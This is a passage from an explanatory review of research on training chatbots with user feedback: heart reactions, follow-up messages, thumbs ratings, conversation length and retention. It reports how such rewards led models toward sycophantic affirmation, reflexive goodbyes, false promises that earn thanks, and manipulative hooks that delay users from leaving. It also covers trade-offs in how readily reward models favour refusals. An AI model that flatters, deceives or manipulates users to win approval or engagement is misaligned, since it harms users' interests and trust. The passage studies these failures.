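Most reward models learn from pairs of replies to the same prompt, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of the reply. Hearts come from unrelated conversations, so a heart may partly reflect the user's mood or an earlier turn. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired preferences and discarded one reply from each pair. A reward model trained on the remaining replies was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. But the labels came from annotators, who have to label every example, so the test doesn't account for users' uneven habits in pressing hearts.

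The label also caused a bias against refusals. People seldom give a heart to an assistant that turns them down, even when the refusal is correct, so P[Love] sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier helped only slightly. The researchers kept the examples and used a separate safety reward to counter the bias. Other kinds of user feedback have the same problem. *WildReward* (2026) found that users complained about correct refusals in their next message.

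On 5,000 later conversations, P[Love] scored a reply with a heart above a reply without one about 85% of the time. Reply length barely affected its scores, but it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. To test it as a forecast, the researchers used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often real users gave hearts when they tried each version.

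That makes P[Love] useful for deciding which model to release, although ten versions is a small sample. None of the ten was trained directly on hearts, and a reward model's mistakes start to matter once a model is trained that way.

### Three weights, three chatbots

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a larger model, Llama 3 70B. All three used a helpfulness reward based on annotators' choices (weight 0.7) and a safety reward (weight 0.3). They differed in the weight on P[Love], which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts, under a method called Mixture of Judges. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies and learned from the one with the highest score, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

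Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million messages. The rates of heart reactions in the table come from those users, while the helpfulness and safety figures come from fixed sets of prompts.

| Weight on P[Love] | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Messages with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
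| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The two gains are about 97 and 280 extra hearts per million messages, on top of roughly 1,000. The 95% confidence interval is 0.7% to 19% for the smaller gain and 19% to 37% for the larger. These intervals were calculated as if every message were independent, but one person may send many, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

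The paper describes the helpfulness losses as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little on a scale without a natural zero. Score differences are more useful, because in a reward model trained on pairs, a reply that scores $d$ points more than another has a predicted chance of $1/(1+e^{-d})$ of being the one an annotator prefers. The drop of 0.25 points at the highest weight therefore means that annotators would prefer the original model's reply about 56% of the time. At the middle weight, they would prefer it about 52% of the time, which is close to a tie.

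The researchers read the replies and found that the most visible change was in tone. Replies from the models trained on heart reactions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their average length hardly changed. The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The two models' replies also contained about half as many follow-up questions as the original model's and tended to close the conversation. In one comparison, the high-scoring reply to a user's greeting says that it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day. With the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when the user typed something unclear.

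Han and colleagues attribute this to users often giving a heart as a friendly way to end a conversation. In the training data, a message with "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to receive a heart, probably because of its timing more than its quality. The reward model learned this association, and the policy learned to say goodbye.

The goodbyes probably explain little of the 28% gain, though. At the highest weight, about 20,800 more messages per million contained "bye". If each was twice as likely as an average message to earn a heart, they would add only about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the gain would then have to come from something else, and the warmer tone is the obvious candidate. The goodbyes were a visible fault, and the number of conversations they affected was far larger than the number of hearts they earned.

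A later Meta team (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) had similar problems with thumbs ratings in *CharacterFlywheel*, which trained chatbots with user-made personalities for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built reward models to predict several user reactions but judged the models unsuitable as direct rewards. Users often gave a thumbs up to a final answer but not to the clarifying question that made it possible, so the thumbs model scored long answers higher than questions. Task scores that cover only the immediate reply have the same bias against asking questions.

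Thumbs up also clustered at the end of conversations, where people exchange thanks and compliments. Nie and colleagues connect this to the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied widely by type of conversation, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict many reactions from the type of conversation without assessing the reply. It could also attribute satisfaction with an earlier turn to the latest one.

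### When users prefer the worse advice

When users sincerely prefer a reply that is bad for them or for someone else, the problem is more serious than an unwanted goodbye, which is easy to spot. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this with advice about personal conflicts.

Researchers first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. On general requests for advice, 11 models endorsed the user's actions 48% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had decided that the poster was. The models still endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

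Three experiments with 2,405 US participants then compared a chatbot that affirmed what the user had done with one that disapproved. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been, how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, and how good the advice was. The table gives the effect of affirmation in points on scales from 1 to 7.

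| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair | Quality rating | Intention to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Participants gave higher ratings to the affirming advice, although it made them less willing to repair the conflict. They also trusted the affirming chatbot more and often described it as objective or fair. In their letters to the other person, they were less likely to apologise or admit fault after affirming advice (50% of letters) than after disapproving advice (75%).

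A gap of half a point on a seven-point scale can matter in training because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group when it calculates advantages. Suppose a reward model has learned the live-chat preference exactly and scores one affirming and one disapproving reply 0.46 points apart. If these are the only two replies in the group, their advantages are +1 and −1, and would be the same if the gap were ten times as large. In a bigger group, other differences between replies would dilute the effect, but a small preference that is always in the same direction can still steer training.

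The first experiment also compared a warm, human-like reply style with a neutral one. The style had no significant effect on participants' belief that they were right or their willingness to repair the relationship. The cheerful tone of Meta's heart-trained models would therefore not by itself produce the harm that Cheng and colleagues measured. That harm came from endorsing what the user had done, so a designer can't remove it by making the agent sound less friendly.

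The experiments are limited as evidence about rewards. They had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval, so some of the preference may be a dislike of criticism. They measured intentions shortly after the advice, rather than whether anyone later apologised. Every participant also had to rate the advice, whereas only a few users of a real product choose to give ratings, and their preference could be stronger or weaker.

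*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. It found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, in 0.076% of them. Excessive validation was the most common way this happened, and users usually sought it and built on it. Someone who wants a belief confirmed is unlikely to give the confirmation a thumbs down.

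Meng (2026), in the *Science* letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, calls sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery, a predictable by-product of rewards based on user preference. Cheng and colleagues' experiments support one step in that argument, that people rate affirming advice more highly, but they didn't train a model on those ratings. Han and colleagues trained models on users' reactions but didn't report whether the models agreed with users more. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is closer to direct evidence because it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, though it also included other changes.

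Meng also questioned the comparison with human advisers. The response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* accepts that no single human baseline fits, since people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. An advice-seeker's friends might side with them more often than strangers on a forum do. The choice of baseline affects how excessive the models' agreement looks, but not the experimental finding that users preferred it.

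### What annotators miss

Replacing users with paid annotators wouldn't remove the preference for flattery. Fortune (2026) quotes an earlier Anthropic study which concluded that human preference judgements probably contribute to sycophancy, and annotators' choices are also preference judgements. Annotators' labels are also noisy. When Nie and colleagues had three annotators compare the same pairs of replies, the reward models they trained agreed with a single annotator's choice only about 60% of the time, compared with over 70% on pairs where all three annotators agreed.

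Annotators also work from guidelines and aren't affected by the result, while users know what they wanted. Su and colleagues describe a tester who had to find a restaurant's phone number and address. The tester asked only for the number, received it and reported success, but the check against the assigned task recorded a failure. In the study this was the tester's mistake, but a real caller who asked only for the number probably wanted nothing else, and would be right to call that a success.

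The Meta experiment suggests that users' reactions capture something annotators' scores miss, which seems to be mostly warmth. The original model had already been trained on helpfulness and safety, yet adding a small weight on heart reactions raised their rate by 9.7% and reduced helpfulness by an amount annotators would barely notice. People want warmth in casual chat but may not want it in a reply about a tax form.

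Ratings can also agree with other measures of satisfaction. Belshaw's *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?* quotes OpenAI's study of how people use ChatGPT, in which messages that asked for information or advice scored higher than messages that asked for a piece of work, both in users' direct feedback and on an automatic satisfaction classifier. Such agreement helps a company find where its product disappoints people, but it doesn't show that either measure distinguishes good advice from pleasant advice.

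A designer can use ratings without making them a direct target of reinforcement learning. Han and colleagues recommend checking P[Love] before releasing a model, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because P[Love] mostly measures positive tone. Nie and colleagues kept annotators' preferences as the main reward and used predicted thumbs up as an extra score when choosing among candidate replies for the model to imitate. Because the chosen reply must be one of a few that existing models already produce, the model has less room to drift towards excessive goodbyes.

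## Satisfaction inferred from what the user says next

A user who never presses a feedback button may still write "that's wrong, I asked for Python" or "perfect, thanks". People write such messages to get a better answer or end the conversation, but they also provide evidence about the last reply. These messages are much more common than heart reactions. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports 101 cases of feedback in 300 conversations. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) shows that a model could improve over several rounds from follow-up messages alone.

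### A reward model built from reactions

*WildReward* trained a reward model on follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. In a sample of 10,000 follow-ups, a language model classified 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and only 1% as positive. The non-neutral follow-ups are therefore nearly all complaints, unlike hearts, which record only approval.

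The labelling model, gpt-oss-120b, first sorted the messages into five levels, based on each message and the request and reply before it.

| Level | Typical message | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | "You didn't answer my question." | 1 |
| Correction | "You calculated the last step wrong." | 2 |
| Neutral | "Okay, next question." | none |
| Positive engagement | "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" | 3 |
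| Satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." | 4 |

The instructions told the labelling model to choose neutral unless it had strong evidence. But if a message was unclear, the model could instead grade the reply, marking a good one as positive engagement and a poor one as rejection. Some of the labels are therefore the model's assessment of the reply rather than the user's reaction.

The second step was meant to find hidden approval among the neutral messages. A neutral message was relabeled as positive if the user expressed approval within two turns of it and the two messages were similar enough in content. This added 12,310 positive examples, an increase of 29%. The evidence for the rule is thin, since the researchers checked only 20 cases and found that 90% supported it.

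In the third step, the labelling model searched the negative examples for complaints about correct refusals and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the final dataset. On test pairs where refusing was right, the smaller of two reward models preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time with the corrections and 28.5% without them. But on harmless requests, it preferred the helpful answer 72.0% of the time with the corrections and 97.0% without them. Because a few hundred labels largely determined how cautious the reward model was, a designer has to choose that level of caution deliberately.

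The researchers then discarded the remaining neutral messages, which left about 186,000 examples. For each reply, the reward model learned to predict the probability that the label $y$ is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and its score is

$$R(x) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(y > k \mid x)$$

where $x$ contains the conversation, the request and the reply. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. No one had to compare two replies to the same prompt.

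On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a reward model, the larger model, with 8 billion parameters, chose the better reply 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional reward model in the comparison. On the more standard RewardBench, it scored 86.0%, well behind the top model's 95.1%. A plausible reason for the difference is that users complain about long, polished answers that turn out to be wrong. With the same amount of data, examples from ten times as many people produced a better reward model.

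The researchers also used the reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B. The model generated eight replies to each prompt, and training made the highest-scoring reply more likely and the lowest-scoring less likely. The model's average score across six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model scored the replies. The largest gains came on two tests of open-ended answers, which another language model graded, so whether real users would find the new replies more satisfying remains untested.

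### Rereading a reply with the follow-up in hand

A designer can also skip the reward model and use the policy itself to interpret the user's reaction. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) observe that a model can often correct its answer when given the user's complaint. Their method therefore measures how likely the model would have been to write the same reply if it had been given the complaint in advance.

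Let $x$ be the conversation so far and $o$ the user's next message. The model computes the probability of every token in its reply twice, once from $x$ alone and once with $o$ added to the prompt as a future message that should guide the answer. For token $i$, call these two probabilities $p_i(x)$ and $p_i(x,o)$; both also depend on the tokens before it. The advantage of the token is the logarithm of their ratio:

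$$A_i = \log \frac{p_i(x,o)}{p_i(x)}$$

Training makes a token more likely if the follow-up raised its probability, and less likely if the follow-up lowered it.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model writes "YES, water is wet." and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." With the complaint in its context, the model would still give YES a high probability, but it would be much less likely to continue. If the comma after YES had a probability of 0.6 without the complaint and 0.03 with it (these numbers are invented), its advantage would be $\log(0.03/0.6) = \log 0.05$, or about −3. The update can make the unwanted words less likely without affecting the answer, whereas a single score for the whole reply would make both less likely.

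Neutral messages need no special treatment. If the user asks for an email and then asks what 27 times 4 is, the second request hardly changes the probability of anything in the email, so the advantages stay close to zero.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations chosen because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B improved on all five main benchmarks, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on a test of general chat but lost 1.2 on hard maths and coding prompts. When the 8B model was trained on a random sample of conversations instead, its gains shrank and its score on the hard prompts fell slightly. Training the 4B model to imitate the replies in the chosen conversations halved its chat score, so the benefit came from the users' reactions, not the replies.

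The log-ratio doesn't distinguish fair complaints from unfair ones. If a user objects to a correct refusal, the refusal probably becomes less likely in hindsight. This method has no equivalent of the 572 corrected labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could push a model towards unsafe behaviour this way, and suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt as a possible defence.

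### Crediting the work before a reaction

In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA), which treats everything between two user messages as one segment and the next user message as evidence about that segment. For an agent that changes bookings, a segment may include looking up an order, checking a rule and sending the customer two messages.

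The customer is a user simulator that attaches a private label to each message, which the agent never sees. A segment earns +1 if the customer then confirms something, provides information the agent asked for or closes the conversation. It earns −1 if the customer asks for clarification, challenges the solution or changes the goal. Vague reactions earn 0. Within a group of attempts at the same task, FACA compares these marks at the same turn number, using the same normalisation as GRPO. The result is a reaction advantage $A^{p}$, which it adds to the advantage $A^{o}$ from a check of the final database:

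$$A = A^{o} + \lambda A^{p}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

The refund example shows why $\lambda$ is small. Suppose the customer challenges the store credit in replies A and C but happily confirms the false promise in reply B. The task check gives A and C an advantage of +0.71 and B −1.41. The reactions give the opposite, −0.71 for A and C and +1.41 for B. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the totals are +0.35 for A and C and −0.71 for B, so the false promise still becomes rarer. At $\lambda = 1$ the two signals cancel, and above 1 the false promise becomes more common.

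This protection disappears when every attempt in a group fails. With no verified success in the group, only the reactions separate the attempts, so a failure that drew thanks ranks above one that drew a complaint. In the 8B model's training, 39% of groups had identical outcomes, either all successes or all failures. FACA can still learn from both kinds of group.

Zhao and colleagues compared FACA with training that was identical except that it used only the outcome as the reward. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three training runs. The two newer test suites, τ² and τ³, extend τ-bench.

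| Domain | 8B, outcome only | 8B, FACA | 14B, outcome only | 14B, FACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ airline | 28.0 | 37.3 | 36.0 | 38.0 |
| τ retail | 52.2 | 43.8 | 58.3 | 56.5 |
| τ² airline | 32.0 | 38.0 | 34.0 | 38.0 |
| τ² retail | 46.5 | 54.4 | 69.0 | 62.3 |
| τ² telecom | 30.7 | 41.2 | 26.3 | 83.6 |
| τ³ airline | 39.3 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.7 |
| τ³ retail | 50.0 | 53.5 | 64.6 | 65.5 |
| τ³ telecom | 29.8 | 53.5 | 50.6 | 82.7 |
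| τ³ banking | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| Average | 34.7 | 40.6 | 42.5 | 52.7 |

The averages make the improvement look broader than it is. For the 14B model, the two telecom rows account for 9.9 of the 10.2 points gained, and the other seven domains together add only 0.3. The 8B model's gains are more evenly spread, but it lost 8.4 points on the original retail tasks.

Telecom wasn't among the training domains. Zhao and colleagues point out that telecom customers carry out steps on their own phones and report what happened, so their next message often shows whether the last instruction worked. A retail customer, by contrast, can't see whether the agent changed the right order.

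In a single-run test with the 8B model, the content and timing of the reactions both mattered. The average was 39.4 with correct reactions, 33.9 when each reaction was credited to a neighbouring segment, and 32.7 with random reactions. Training on the outcome alone gave 34.7. The simulator supplied reliable labels for these reactions, but real customers provide only their words, so a deployed version would need a classifier, which could mislabel some reactions.

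### What reactions add, and how they mislead

Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from such reactions. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that training on them improved results on MTBench, a test of multi-turn chat, but not on a harder benchmark. It also found that using feedback to rewrite a poor answer was not necessarily better than having a strong model answer from scratch.

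In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the problem lies partly in the evaluation. They planted errors in good answers, for instance by reversing a condition in a program, and asked models to improve the answers with or without feedback about the error. With feedback, a large model's repair rate rose from 86.3% to 95.6%, and a small model's from 42.7% to 77.9%. Just saying that something was wrong also helped a little. On real conversations, the large model's rate rose from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%.

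A strong judge then compared the two versions in the cases where only the version with feedback had fixed the problem. The judge preferred the large model's repaired answer only 54.6% of the time with planted errors, and 34% of the time in real conversations. It did worst on errors that a model of similar ability couldn't find unaided, and it tended to favour changes of style. A designer who replaces user reactions with a judge may therefore lose information that the judge can't supply.

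The evidence from planted errors is stronger than the evidence from real conversations. In the real conversations, another model judged whether an answer had fixed the problem, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human annotator's (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The study tested revisions of single answers and did not train a model on the feedback.

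Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that only 47.9% of real feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Much of the rest is personal, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A reward model shared by all users would penalize a good recipe because of that message. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a user's past revision requests to steer later replies to that user alone, without retraining the model.

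Small misreadings of users' reactions can do serious damage over longer periods. Most projects in this area, including *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026), train models for a fixed number of steps. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), Kongsilp instead let small models keep learning for weeks or months. Each day a model with 0.6 billion parameters attempted 30 purchases in a simulated shop. A separate model read the customers' reactions, and each night the shopping model trained on the attempts that seemed to have pleased them. When it trained on attempts selected by their true outcome instead, its score on unseen tasks rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

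The first version of the reaction reader was trained mostly on the data behind WildReward, and it scored "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. The second version was trained on more varied conversations but still made this kind of mistake. In three of five runs, the shopping model trained on one to three of these polite but failed conversations on the first night, after which its score fell to between 0 and 3 and it almost stopped buying anything.

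A third version first checked whether the user's message clearly judged the result. It misread 1.0% of polite complaints and messages giving up as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. After two weeks, four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60, close to the scores from training on the true outcome. But by day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at most 10% of the attempts they learned from were failures. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when attempts were selected by their true outcome. Kongsilp leaves the cause of the decline open, because some earlier runs had learned from even fewer attempts and kept their gains for two weeks.

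These are very small models with simulated customers, and they trained on so few examples that one misleading example could dominate a night's training. A large assistant trained on millions of messages wouldn't collapse because of one polite goodbye, but it could still acquire the same bias if the component that interprets user reactions consistently classified courtesy as success.

### Thanks now, discovery later

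A more accurate reader wouldn't help when a customer sincerely thanks the agent for something it didn't do. In the simulated shop, customers knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp also ran the third reader on τ²-bench, where the customer sees only the conversation. One customer asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights, and thanked it and left even though it hadn't done so. The reader correctly recognised the thanks, so the failed conversation became a lesson.

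About 80% of the accepted conversations were failures of this kind. The larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from 25% to 2% on airline tasks, while the same model trained on true outcomes rose from 28% to 35%. This is the clearest evidence that training an agent on sincere thanks can make it fail more often. Across all domains, however, both versions got worse, and with only three runs each, the overall difference between them wasn't statistically significant.

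Reply B in the refund example has the same problem. The customer who receives its false promise writes "Thanks, this solves it", which gets the highest WildReward label. If the customer instead receives reply A's honest offer of store credit, they may ask again for cash, which looks like a complaint. The hindsight method doesn't catch the false promise either, because nothing in a grateful follow-up would make the model rate the promise as less likely.

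The customer discovers the error a week or two later, when the money hasn't arrived. They may then complain to another department or to the bank, or not complain at all. Even if they return to the same chat, the complaint may count against the wrong reply. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* lists as a limitation that it attributes feedback to the most recent response, which here might be a harmless "You're welcome".

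Zeng and colleagues train an assistant to draft a reply, predict what the user will say and revise the draft if the predicted reaction looks dissatisfied. A fixed list of word rules classifies the predicted reaction. A question mark or a word such as "wrong" or "instead" counts as dissatisfaction, and clear acceptance lets the draft through. The rules don't check the answer itself, so a wrong answer can pass if the assistant predicts that the user will accept it.

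In maths, these rules flagged 95.6% of simulated users' reactions to wrong answers and 19.6% of their reactions to right ones. But the simulated user had reference information about the problem and could object to a wrong answer. The refund customer has no such information, so an accurate prediction of "Thanks!" would lead the agent to send the false promise. In Zeng and colleagues' training, the reward still comes mainly from checking the finished task, which limits the damage.

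The obvious remedy is to ask for the user's opinion later. *RLHS* (2025) does this in simulation. After a user acts on the assistant's advice, for example by buying a product, a model simulates what happens next, and the user gives feedback only then. The paper's concern is that rewarding immediate satisfaction also rewards a chatbot for raising false expectations. Real services could wait for real consequences, and Kongsilp suggests using returned items and cancelled bookings as signals because politeness doesn't influence them. However, these signals arrive late, and someone has to connect them to the conversations that caused them. For the refund, the shop can avoid the wait by checking its payment records as soon as the chat ends, since they show that the refund is missing long before the customer notices.

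## Conversation length and return visits as rewards

Return visits are another source of evidence about satisfaction, and companies already record them. A customer may thank an agent out of politeness, but few people return to a product for that reason. Return visits and conversation length are the two main parts of engagement, which is how much and how often people use an agent. Engagement data covers every user, including the large majority who never rate a reply.

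Return visits are awkward to use as a reward. A company that measures retention after 30 days has to wait 30 days for each label and keep the same chatbot running for the same people throughout. By then a user may have received hundreds of replies, and the company can't tell from the record which of them influenced whether the user returned. Designers therefore reward some early behaviour that predicts return visits instead.

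### Chai's three labels

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, ran an early test of this idea at Chai, an app where people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that the company had fine-tuned on novels. The researchers trained a small reward model on users' behaviour and used it to score four candidate replies from the chatbot, sending the user the one with the highest score. They did this without reinforcement learning.

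They compared three ways of labelling a past reply as good. One required the user to carry on with the conversation, another required the user not to press the button that requests a different reply, and the third required both. They then tested each of the three reward models on its own group of new users for 30 days, while a control group used the chatbot without a reward model. The table shows changes relative to the control group.

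| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative gains. If 10% of the comparison group were still active on day 30, the best reward model would have raised that to about 13%.

The reward model that produced the longest conversations produced the smallest gain in retention. The one that avoided replies people wanted to replace hardly lengthened conversations, but its gain in retention was about twice as large. The uncertainty on each retention figure is about 4.5 points, so that difference is probably real, but the difference between the last two rows may not be. The reason for the larger gain is less clear, because requests for another reply fell by 8% to 9% in all three groups.

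Conversation length also depends on things other than the reply's content. When Irvine and colleagues delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter.

*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar split in the logs of Zo, a Microsoft chatbot, where people with longer sessions tended to come back less often. This is only a correlation, and some of the long sessions may have come from curious people who never planned to return.

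### Screening a substitute for retention

The recommendation team at Pinterest, an app for finding and saving images, describes in more detail how to choose an early signal (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*). They require the signal to be associated with later visits, to be visible during the session or soon after, and to still predict later visits once other signals are taken into account.

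The team studied people who had used the app on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. It recorded what they did on a given day and whether they then became regular users, which meant being active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% did. A statistical model trained on hundreds of thousands of examples predicted this only moderately well. Given one person who became a regular user and one who didn't, it rated the first as more likely to become one 65% to 70% of the time.

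During the screening, some signals predicted opposite outcomes depending on how they were measured. People who clicked on more images than usual were more likely to become regular users, but they had often seen more images too. When the researchers measured clicks per image shown, relative to each person's recent habits, more clicking predicted less later use. Saving images and following a trail of related ones remained good signs of later use under both measures. Chatbot designers who counted thanks or follow-up questions would need a similar correction for conversation length, because long conversations contain more of both.

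Even a signal that passes the screening can fail in use. One of the new rewards penalised images that a user opened and closed within a second without doing anything further. In the first live test, overall results on the home page improved, but longer measurement showed that retention was getting worse among less active users. A half-second limit worked better for them. With separate limits, activity rose slightly in both groups. Sessions with at least one meaningful action, for example, increased by 0.16%.

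### One behaviour, two meanings

Search engines have long treated a visit of more than 30 seconds to a linked page as a sign that the page was useful. Many now put an AI-generated summary above the links. A long visit may then mean that the summary left the question unanswered, or that it made the user curious to read more.

*From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of predicting users' ratings of these overviews, on a scale from 1 to 5, in 1,318 searches. A fixed rule based on visit time had a correlation of 0.29 with the ratings. A language model trained to interpret each action using the query, the overview and the text of the linked page reached 0.46. Context helped, but the model's predictions were still off by more than a point on average.

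Conversation length is just as ambiguous, so a designer who includes it in a reward has to decide whether it counts for or against the agent. The old telephone systems subtracted a point for every turn, whereas Chai's first label favoured replies that kept the conversation going. Suppose someone needs 15 messages to fix a printer with an assistant's help, then spends another 15 writing a story with it for fun. No single weight on length suits both halves of the conversation, because a penalty would count the story against the assistant and a bonus would reward it for dragging out the repair.

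Return visits can also reflect either satisfaction or an unresolved problem. A customer who comes back to a shop's agent the next day may like the service, or may be there because a promised refund never arrived.

### When people use more than they want

Rewarding conversation length can fail even in a product that people use for pleasure, made by a company that cares only about its users' welfare. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows why with the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more or may hope that the host will take the bowl away, and the host can't tell which from the empty bowl alone.

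Their model was written for social media feeds, but the items in it could equally be a chatbot's replies. It splits the user into a considered self and an impulsive self. After each item, the considered self still wants more with probability $q$. With probability $p$, the item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user carries on whether or not the considered self wants to. An item is worth $\bar v$ on average while the considered self is interested and nothing afterwards. Every item also costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. If the user visits at all, the expected length $T$ and net benefit $S$ of a session are

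$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the user wants. The second covers the part that continues only on impulse, which adds length but reduces the benefit. The considered self decides whether to visit, and stays away if the expected benefit is negative.

The table gives an invented case with $\bar v = 1.4$ and $W = 1$.

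| Version of the product | $q$ | $p$ | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |
| More interesting | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Harder still | 0.80 | 0.67 | 7 | 0 |
| Slightly harder again | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 (no visit) | 0 |

The second and third versions both lengthen the session from 5 items to 6, but one makes the user better off and the other halves the user's benefit. A company that sees only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the product harder to stop using, sessions get longer until the user gains nothing from a visit, and then the user suddenly quits.

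Return visits are more informative in this model because the considered self decides whether to come back. But they only show that a visit is worth something. The user comes back to both the second and third versions, although the second is worth more than twice as much as the third.

The model describes what could happen but doesn't show how often real products are in this position. It also assumes that people can correctly predict what an average visit is worth to them. Kleinberg and colleagues add that impulsive appeal isn't always bad. If the items that are hardest to put down are also more valuable, length and benefit can rise together for a while before they diverge.

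### Replies that delay a goodbye

People sometimes talk to companion apps for longer without enjoying it more. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), 1,161 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye. The companion answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies modelled on real apps. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

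After the neutral farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. The most effective alternative was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", after which they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Even a reply in which the companion grabbed the user by the arm kept people for 63 seconds, partly because some wrote back to object. About three quarters of a sample of participants who replied to the manipulative messages repeated that they were leaving.

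A second experiment with 1,160 people compared the hook with the neutral farewell. The hook raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale but did not significantly change how much people expected to enjoy further conversation. It worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of chat.

A label like Chai's first one would strongly favour the hook over a polite farewell, which lets the user leave and so would usually count as a bad reply. Meta's heart-trained models had the opposite fault of saying goodbye too often.

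Retention might not correct the problem either. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, from 0 to 100. The average was 46 for a neutral reply, 74 for the grabbed arm, 70 for a plea not to leave and 43 for the hook. The hook, which delayed people the longest, caused no measurable increase in their intention to quit. But these are stated intentions after a single exchange, and people might tire of a companion that used the hook every evening.

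People may also need to notice a tactic before they can resist it. According to the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt*, a later summary of the research, curiosity was less effective at keeping people in a conversation when they saw a manipulative motive. But the 34 participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) often missed subtle manipulation or took it for ordinary chatbot behaviour.

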